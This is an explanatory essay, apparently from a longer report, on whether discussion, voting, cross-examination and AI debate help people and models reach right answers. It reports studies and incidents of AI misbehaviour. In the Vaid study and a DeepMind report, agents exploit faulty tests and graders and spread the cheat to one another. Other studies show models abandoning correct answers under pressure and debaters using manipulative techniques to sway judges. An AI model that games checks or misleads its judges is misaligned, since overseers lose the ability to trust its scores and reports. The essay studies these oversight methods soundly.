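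However, discussion can help people a great deal when someone can show that an answer is right. One puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need checking, because the rule holds whatever is behind it. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9% of people working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

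Voting could not have achieved this. If each of five people independently has a 9% chance of being right, a majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Only about 40% of such groups would contain anyone who could solve the puzzle alone, so some groups must have worked out the answer together rather than been persuaded by a member who already had it.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such problems "demonstrable". In a 1986 paper, he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrability. The group must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) found that on such problems, the member with the right answer nearly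 always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident.

A smudged fingerprint doesn't meet these conditions well, because an examiner can point to a faint ridge but can't prove that it was on the finger. Neither does an estimate based on a guess. A wrong calculation in a scientific paper does meet them, so if only one reviewer notices it, that reviewer may convince the others in discussion but would lose a vote.

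### Models that discuss their answers

Yilun Du and colleagues (2023) helped popularise a method in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. After a few rounds, a program takes the most common answer. Du and colleagues reported that this improved accuracy. Researchers usually call the method "multi-agent debate", but "multi-agent discussion" describes it better, because no copy has to defend a side and no outside judge decides.

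The method combines discussion with voting, so either could cause an improvement. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by also counting the votes before any discussion. The study tested two small models, in groups of five copies, on seven sets of questions in subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

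| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five separate answers, then a vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion did best on average for both models, and more discussion made the results worse. But discussion slightly beat voting for Qwen on medical questions, and by a little more when the copies were told to act as specialists such as a doctor and a psychologist.

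Choi and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a mathematical model. For example, a copy might start with an urn holding six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears five answers from copies like itself and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, which makes nine right balls out of 15, still 60%. One group may happen to hear mostly right answers and drift towards the truth while another drifts away from it, but each copy's expected accuracy stays the same however long they talk.

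Discussion can make the final vote worse even if it leaves each copy as accurate as before. If five copies of a model vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The argument assumes that the other copies whose answers a model is shown are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, and that the model counts their answers without giving good reasons more weight than bad ones. Human discussion works on demonstrable problems because people do give good reasons more weight. Whether models behave as the argument assumes therefore has to be tested, and these two models did behave that way. On arithmetic, where answers are fully demonstrable, the majority of five separate Qwen answers was right 99% of the time. After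 five rounds of discussion, it was right 67% of the time, less than the 81% that one copy achieved alone.

Discussion would help a lot if the models never abandoned a right answer. When Choi and colleagues prevented any copy that gave a right answer from changing it, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 83%. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answers. They also tried telling copies to keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or sometimes to switch to the majority's answer. Both worked better than ordinary discussion, but neither beat the simple vote on average.

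Model judges seem to have the same problem. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on judging whether another model's solution was correct. In the discussions, three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. The best discussion, among three copies of one Qwen model, was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for that model alone. The best discussion among different models was right 84.52% of the time, 3.29 percentage points below its strongest member. With voting, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

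Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident judge that is wrong can persuade one that was right. The judges also had a reference answer to compare each solution with, which left them less to discover together. Discussion might find errors better when there is no answer key, although the models that reviewed conference papers also moved towards one another's scores rather than the human scores.

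These results come mostly from small models, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument. A larger Qwen model showed no benefit from discussion on school mathematics problems, scoring 94.0% after two rounds and 94.3% with a simple vote. Both scores were so high that there was little left to correct.

### An accepted cheat

Models that share their work can pick up behaviors as well as opinions from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, models that can use tools and work through a task by themselves.

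Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the problem. A cheating agent could make its program print whatever answer the faulty test expected.

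Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The 94% and 4% figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

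The comparison between 94% and 4% may exaggerate the effect, because cheats are likely to appear first on the problems that tempt agents most. When Vaid deliberately put one accepted cheat into the file, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for the same model, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The starting rate of 44% was probably high because the agents had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working by themselves to cheat.

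Rejecting a cheat reduced later cheating but did not stop it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In a separate experiment, a model reviewed the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the file, where the next agent could see how to cheat. Of the 172 agents who saw one, 59 (34%) cheated themselves.

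Vaid considers two explanations, and both are probably right. Agents take an accepted label as a sign that cheating is allowed, which explains why the same code spread less when marked as rejected. They also learn a working method from the code itself, which explains why many copied it even when it was marked as rejected. To stop the spread, an owner may therefore have to remove rejected work from the shared file as well as label it, though Vaid has not yet tested this.

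Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and, instead of copying it, reported the faulty test every time. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

A similar episode happened without researchers planting anything. Import AI (2026) quotes a report from Google DeepMind on 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems and sharing what they learned in a common library. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes the trick spread through the library, and the agents used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

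### Separate verdicts first

These findings support having checkers record their own verdicts before they learn anyone else's, and discuss them afterwards. The separate verdicts are usually the better guide when the problem is a matter of judgement, as with a smudged fingerprint. When someone can demonstrate the answer, discussion may work better than any vote, and having people write down their views first does little to hinder the discussion.

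Recording verdicts before the discussion also makes it possible to check whether it helped. Suppose two reviewers disagree about 20 of 100 papers, then agree about all 100 after discussing them. If 15 wrong verdicts became right and five right ones became wrong, the discussion helped, and if the numbers were reversed, it did harm. The final verdicts alone would show perfect agreement in both cases. A developer can make this comparison for a panel of models, using questions with known answers, before deciding whether to let the models discuss their verdicts.

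Warnings also need to come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent told the team that the test was faulty and that cheating was against the rules. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the file already showed it as accepted. A reviewer who objects after the editor has announced a decision may be at a similar disadvantage, though these experiments tested only models.

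Recording everything takes time, and the Office of the Inspector General expected its documentation rules to require more examiners or fewer cases. A blind verifier might still have misidentified Mayfield, because the two prints had up to ten similar points. The Spanish police rejected the match early on, but the FBI withdrew it only after the Spanish police sent another man's prints for comparison.

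## Cross-examination in experiments and in trial records

Wigmore based his praise of cross-examination on lawyers' experience. Psychologists can test his view by staging an event and comparing people's answers with what happened. They have studied children more than adults, partly because many courts have made it easier for children to give evidence but have left cross-examination unchanged.

### Children who gave up correct answers

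Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child to describe the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child had tried on handcuffs. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview and then had a second interview, modelled on cross-examination, in which the interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, correct or not. For each answer, the interviewer asked a series of questions, many of them leading, muddled or irrelevant, and then gave a reason for not believing the child, such as that someone had told the child to say it.

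Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne's *Disorder in the courtroom* (2012), a review of this research, reports that 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all of them. They were as likely to change correct answers as wrong ones. Their accuracy under cross-examination did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by chance, even among children who had made no mistakes in the first interview. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds, these older children were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

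To check whether repeating the questions was enough to make children less accurate, Sarah O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original questions again. These children also became less accurate, but the drop was several times larger after cross-examination. Another experiment tested whether cross-examination had damaged the children's memories. A week afterwards, an adult who had gone on the outing asked the original questions once more, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. Most of them apparently still remembered the visit and had given in to the cross-examiner.

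Real child witnesses also change their answers. In the trial transcripts Zajac and colleagues studied, 75% of children aged five to thirteen who had reported sexual abuse changed some part of their testimony under cross-examination, and some withdrew the allegation. Unlike the transcripts, the experiments can show which version was true, but they used pleasant or harmless events, familiar rooms and at most 40 or so questions, while a real cross-examination can last for hours. The seriousness of a trial may also make children hold on to the truth more firmly.

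Most of the experiments followed a script, so the questioner could not respond to what a child said. Angela Crossman and colleagues instead asked experienced trial lawyers to question 12 children aged three to five, whom an interviewer had repeatedly misled about an earlier event. Many children who had come to believe something false gave accurate answers under cross-examination. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but with so few children, only a very large improvement could have reached significance.

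Cross-examination may therefore work better on testimony that someone else has shaped. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 children in two age groups, averaging about six and nine years old. They coached some children to report wrongdoing they had not seen, coached others to deny wrongdoing they had seen, and left a third group uncoached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. More of them then told the truth about the wrongdoing under cross-examination than when the first interview was repeated. But cross-examination also made uncoached children take back true accusations and made children less accurate about neutral events.

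### What an unchanged answer is worth

Cross-examination can help a jury even when it makes a witness's answers less accurate, because jurors hear both the first answer and the changed one. Suppose a witness answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, then under cross-examination changes 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. That corrects 12 errors and creates 24, so 68 of the final answers are right. But of the 64 answers the witness left unchanged, 56 (88%) are right. Jurors who put more trust in the unchanged answers would be better informed than before, while jurors who believed all the witness's final answers would be worse informed.

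The improvement from 80% to 88% depends on the witness giving up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The five- and six-year-olds did not, so a jury would have learned nothing from which answers they kept. Goldman makes the same point about followers who agree with a guru whether or not the guru is right.

### Adults questioned by a barrister

Adults also yield to cross-examination, though less completely. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone, while others watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions. The students who had talked to a partner picked up each other's mistakes and remembered the theft less accurately.

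About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students, having learned that changing their answers on four points would help an imaginary client. Of the 22 students, 73% changed at least one of these answers and 14% changed three, but nobody changed all four. They changed both correct and incorrect answers, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. After cross-examination, the students who had watched the video alone were no longer more accurate than those who had discussed it.

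The experiment was small. The barrister also questioned every student, so it can't show how much accuracy they would have lost over the four weeks without the questioning. The experiments with children suggest that forgetting and repetition explain only part of such a decline.

### Testing an answer or wearing down a witness

A question tests an answer if a witness who is right would probably reply differently from one who is wrong. Asking how dark the room was is a test, because the reply may conflict with other evidence about the lighting. Owens's method of comparing a disputed detail with the undisputed facts around it is also a test. Telling a child that someone else made up the story is hardly a test, because a frightened child may agree whether or not someone did.

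Some questions confuse even witnesses who remember an event well. Mark Kebbell and colleagues (2010) showed people a video of an assault, then asked some of them simple questions about it and others questions such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" The second group's answers were 41% less accurate. Someone who clearly remembers the woman going in could reasonably answer either yes or no, so an answer marked wrong may come from an accurate memory.

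Leading questions seem to harm adults' accuracy less consistently. In a small experiment from 2000, Kebbell and David Giles found that negatives and double negatives reduced accuracy but leading questions did not. A later experiment by other researchers found that leading questions also reduced accuracy. Adults may notice what a lawyer wants and resist it, which is harder for a young child talking to an adult in authority.

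Lawyers have reasons to ask less informative questions. Zajac and colleagues cite legal textbooks that advise lawyers to take their own witnesses through events in order but to approach an opponent's witness indirectly. One textbook calls open questions "disastrous" in cross-examination because the witness may add something that hurts the lawyer's case. This advice makes sense for a lawyer who wants to control what the jury hears, but it discourages the questions that get the most accurate answers from children, such as asking them to tell everything that happened.

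### Two partisans or two neutral investigators

Opposing lawyers also decide what evidence to look for and what to show the court. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared this adversary procedure with inquisitorial ones, in which people present evidence on behalf of the court. In their first experiment, with Allan Lind, they led some participants to expect that a defendant was guilty. This expectation influenced verdicts less when two opposing people presented the facts than when one person presented the same facts.

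In a later experiment on finding evidence, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked down an old friend, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the question was whether the stabbing was self-defence. The students could buy facts with points they believed were worth money, and the price rose with each fact, much as evidence becomes harder to find as an investigation goes on. Half the students worked for a client, and their pay depended partly on winning. The others were to help the court reach a fair decision.

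The partisans searched harder only when the evidence was against them. When only a quarter of the facts helped their client, they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for students working for the court. When half or three quarters of the facts were helpful, the number bought did not differ significantly between the two groups. The partisans then passed on almost no unfavourable facts, while the students working for the court passed on nearly the same mixture they had found. Partisans withheld slightly less when they thought their opponent was also a partisan, which the researchers had not expected.

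The weaker side's extra effort can distort the evidence a court receives. Students acting as partisans against other partisans bought an average of 27.5 facts when a quarter of the facts favoured their side, and 17 when three quarters did. If each side showed only its favourable facts, the court would see about 7 for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger one. The weaker side would have 35% of the evidence shown, although only 25% of the facts supported it. A judge who simply counted facts would think the case closer than it was. This distortion could protect someone who looks guilty from a hasty verdict, but it would also help a side that deserves to lose.

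Michael Block and colleagues (2000) tested how well inquisitorial and adversary procedures reveal a fact that one side wants to hide. Inquisitorial questioning revealed the fact more often when only that side knew it, but the adversary procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. Milgrom and Roberts's theory gives a reason to expect this, because an opponent can make up for a decision-maker's ignorance only by knowing something the decision-maker does not.

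Experiments with students can isolate one incentive at a time, because researchers can change who pays a lawyer while keeping the facts the same. They can't show how often trials reach the right result. The law students had little training, and they bought true facts from an experimenter, so no witness could lie or misremember. Nobody had a legal duty to disclose what they found. The inquisitorial side of the comparison also wasn't much like a court in which the judge investigates, because Lind and colleagues replaced the partisans with neutral lawyers and left the decision-maker passive. Their experiment is better evidence about how being paid by one side affects lawyers than about which country's courts are more accurate.

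### Trials that convicted innocent people

Trial records show how lawyers deal with real experts, but usually nobody knows whether the verdict was right. Garrett and Neufeld (2009) avoided this problem in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* by studying Americans whom DNA tests had cleared after their convictions. They found 156 such people whose trials had included forensic testimony, and obtained transcripts for 137. They counted testimony as invalid if its conclusions misstated the scientific data or had no supporting data, and had law students check the classifications.

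Prosecution experts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60%. The invalid testimony came from 72 experts at 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states. Most of it was about blood types or hair comparisons.

In the trial of Gary Dotson, whom a jury convicted of rape in 1979, an analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. But the woman also had type B blood, and the sample contained her bodily fluids too. The type B substances could all have come from her, so any man could have been the source of the semen. The laboratory test was sound, but the analyst misstated to the jury what it showed.

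Asking about the woman's blood type and what it meant for the result could have exposed the problem. Garrett and Neufeld report that defence lawyers in the trials they studied rarely asked such questions, objected to invalid testimony or called an expert of their own. Only 19 trials had a defence expert. These experts all gave valid testimony and often pointed out mistakes by the prosecution's analysts. Most lawyers can't be expected to find such mistakes without scientific help, and courts often refused to pay for it.

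Having a defence expert was not always enough to prevent a conviction. At Gerald Davis's trial, a defence expert who earned $100 for the case said it was an "absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not Davis's. The jury convicted Davis anyway, and an appeal court accepted the prosecution analyst's explanation that bacteria had caused a misleading result.

The study can't show how often cross-examination fails, because everyone in it had been wrongly convicted. If a lawyer exposed a bad analyst and the jury acquitted, the case could not be included. Most of the trials took place in the 1980s, and 93% concerned sexual assault, so the 60% figure doesn't describe forensic testimony in general. Garrett and Neufeld don't claim that the invalid testimony caused the convictions, since there was nearly always other evidence. They do establish that invalid testimony from many different analysts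 could go unchallenged in serious trials, including those of ten defendants who were sentenced to death.

### The right to question the analyst

Three months after the study appeared, the US Supreme Court cited it in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors in a drug case had proved that a substance was cocaine by giving the jury sworn certificates from a state laboratory, without calling the analysts to testify. The Court ruled, five to four, that this violated the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him.

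Massachusetts argued that questioning the analysts would add little, because they were reporting a neutral scientific test. The majority replied that many laboratories belong to the police, and that analysts may feel pressure to help the prosecution. An analyst who had invented a result might reconsider under oath, and the prospect of questioning would deter some analysts from doing so. Cross-examination might also reveal poor training or judgement. The certificates stated only that the substance contained cocaine, so at trial the defence did not know which tests the analysts had used.

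The Court cited Garrett and Neufeld's 60% as the share of cases in which invalid testimony had contributed to the conviction, which is more than they had claimed. Their evidence also doesn't fit the Court's argument well, because in all 137 trials the prosecution's analysts testified in court, where the defence could question them. The study is therefore evidence that confrontation often fails to expose an incompetent analyst, not that trials go wrong without it.

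This doesn't refute the argument about deterrence, because trial transcripts can't show how many false reports analysts never wrote because they expected to be questioned. The right to question analysts is also worth having even if many lawyers use it badly, since without it even a good lawyer couldn't expose errors this way. The majority conceded that there may be better ways to check a forensic test, such as repeating it, but said that the Constitution guarantees this one. It would have ruled the same way if every analyst had the skill of Marie Curie, so the decision doesn't establish how well cross-examination finds errors.

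### What useful questioning depends on

The experiments and trial records suggest that cross-examination helps only under several conditions. The questioner needs enough skill and money to recognise a bad answer, as Dotson's case illustrates. The other side must also disclose the basis for the testimony, because a lawyer who receives only the word "cocaine" can't ask whether the analyst misread a machine. Penalties for lying help deter deliberate falsehood if someone might detect it, but they do little about a witness who is sincerely mistaken.

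The person deciding also has to understand and remember the answer. At Drew Whitley's trial, the prosecution's analyst had examined hair fragments from a stocking mask. In response to a question from the trial judge, she agreed that she could not say the hairs were Whitley's. The prosecutor nevertheless told the jury that she had had "no doubt" they were his. When the defence objected, the judge told jurors that he remembered her saying she could not identify the hairs, but that their own recollection would prevail. They convicted Whitley despite the analyst's answer, and DNA tests later cleared him.

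### Questioning a model

In *LM vs LM*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) proposed having one model cross-examine another about a factual claim. They reasoned that a false claim will often conflict with other things the same model says. Suppose a model states that a novelist won a prize in 1950. The examining model might ask when the novelist's first book appeared and which book won the prize. If the model replies that the first book came out in 1953, at least one of its answers must be wrong. On four sets of questions, they found that this method detected false claims better than the others they tried.

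These questions test an answer without pressuring the model to change it, but they can't expose an error that is consistent with all the model's other answers. If the model learned the same wrong date from many documents, its answers may agree perfectly, and an examining model trained on the same documents may not detect the error.

Pressure affects models much as it affected the children. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) gave ten models classification questions and then challenged their answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate. These models are now old, and current ones may change their answers less often or on different questions, so a developer who wants to use cross-examination has to measure this effect in the specific model being used.

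Equal skill is easier to arrange for models than for lawyers, since the same model can ask the questions and answer them. Disclosure is harder to arrange. A questioner can read everything a model has written in a conversation but usually can't trace a claim to the text the model learned it from, and the model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A model also has nothing comparable to a witness's fear of prison for perjury. During training, developers can penalise only the false answers they detect. A person who reads the exchange may also misunderstand a technical answer, as a juror can.

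Models have one advantage as witnesses, because a developer can reset a model, as in the debates with saved copies, and ask it the same questions in neutral and in hostile wording. The developer can use questions whose correct answers are known. If the model retracts correct answers as often as wrong ones, a retraction is not evidence that the original answer was wrong.

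## Experiments in which models argue before a judge

Researchers usually test judged debate on questions whose answers they know, so that they can measure how often the judge (a person or a weaker model) is right. With two answers to choose from, a judge who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

The debaters have to know something the judge doesn't, so many experiments use a short story that only the debaters can read. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, from which debaters can show the judge certified quotations. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training from human feedback, where people rate an answer after hearing only one side.

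Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that when debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) made model debaters more persuasive, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, model judges were then right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier success probably came from debaters passing on facts that the judge had no other way to learn.

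### People who changed their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and hid nothing from them. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

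The study involved 507 people in five experiments. In the main one, 92 people read a debate, and the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, 80 people questioned a single consultant, and the share who were right fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
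| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The final score after debate is weak evidence on its own, since 92 people tossing coins would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started unusually low, and people who score low by guessing tend to move back towards 50% when they guess again. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Only four of the 23 people who changed their answers gave up a right one, whereas nine or ten would have done so if they had changed regardless of the truth.

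Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, about equally in both directions, and raised people's confidence more. A developer who measured only people's confidence would have preferred consultancy.

Debate helped people most when they started with a false picture of the whole subject, such as believing that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The share of them who were right rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

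The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them. They counted it as true, for example, that 3D printing has made it possible to manufacture human organs, a claim a well-informed person could reasonably reject.

### Model judges with less to learn

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to model judges, with mixed results. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though a change of that size could be due to chance. The accuracy of three other commercial models did not change significantly. All three small open models became less accurate, with Google's Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

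The commercial models started with high scores, probably because the facts were in their training text. A judge that already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can still be persuaded of a wrong one. The small models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggested a similar pattern, with debate helping least when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. But people differ from models in many ways besides ability, so the comparison doesn't establish that the gap in ability between judge and debaters explains why people gained more.

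Carro and colleagues instructed some judge models to hold a false belief about the subject, so that they would have an error to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told each judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to abandon that view if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept a false answer may have been following the first instruction.

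### Juries after a debate

Human judges did better voting in groups than judging alone. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

Majority voting normally produces much of that advantage. In the experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of people were right after the debate. A majority of three independent checkers with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

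Discussion did not help in another experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards. Unlike the answer to a card puzzle, a fact about aviation policy is hard to prove in a short conversation.

The model juries had three or seven members. The researchers instructed some members to start with a true belief and others with a false one, so that one side had a majority of one. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of members in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the jury had to agree, 54% of members in the minority and 5% of those in the majority changed their answer.

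This conformity would do less harm if judges that were wrong changed their verdicts more readily than judges that were right, but that happened only in juries made up of different models.

| Jury | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
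| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The reversal was statistically significant for juries of seven but not for juries of three. Among juries of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed juries from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model juries fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Juries of seven were not significantly more accurate than juries of three in any version.

Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when all the judges are alike. But the models may instead have held on to the false beliefs more firmly because of how they interpreted the instructions. Members of the mixed juries also differed in two ways at once, in their underlying model and in their invented personal background. Given this evidence, a developer could reasonably try mixed juries, but should compare them with a simple vote, which the researchers did not test for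 mixed juries.

### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters choose their positions. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were programming contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

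The experiment covered five pairs of debater and judge. In three pairs, the judge did better with a critic than after consultancy, and in the other two the critic made no difference. The benefit in those three pairs came largely from catching wrong solutions. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, and rejected about as many right ones as they did after consultancy. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

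The researchers concluded that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A review of transcripts found that, in the successful pairs, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always checked the work themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, checked the work itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

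Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added three pairs working on mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 61% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would have 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

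| Task and models (debater, judge) | Solution only | Solution and consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
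| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On mathematics, every judge did worse after consultancy than after reading the solution alone, because the solver's defence persuaded judges to approve wrong answers. A debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge. The gpt-oss judge, for example, scored 0.07 higher after a full debate than after consultancy, but no higher than when it saw only the solution. The comparison with the solution alone, in the first column, is stricter, and full debate does clearly better in four of the eight pairs.

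A single critique helped about as much as a full debate for the more capable pairs, so a developer who only wants a verdict can skip the rebuttals.

In the newer report's successful Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identifies) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made more of its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were likely "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check it. If so, the judge adds little, and a developer could use the critic's verdict directly.

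One reader objected that a critic who may agree with the solver is not an opponent, and that the method is just an elaborate way of grading. The method is indeed closer to peer review than to cross-examination, and it does not test whether debate works when one side gains by misleading the judge.

### Arguments written to exploit bias

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges with debates between two models. The models accused different suspects in a detective story, and only one suspect was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had one model use one of four manipulative techniques: repeating a point from early in the debate to anchor the judge's opinion, using fallacies, adding professional jargon, or arguing at greater length. That model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

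Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the four techniques moved their verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Before the experiment, six models judged each manipulated debate and its plain version. The researchers kept the manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on arguments that had already worked on at least one model. This selection is reasonable for testing whether people can be misled, because a model trained to win would also discard arguments that failed, but it makes the figure a poor estimate of how often ordinary debates mislead people.

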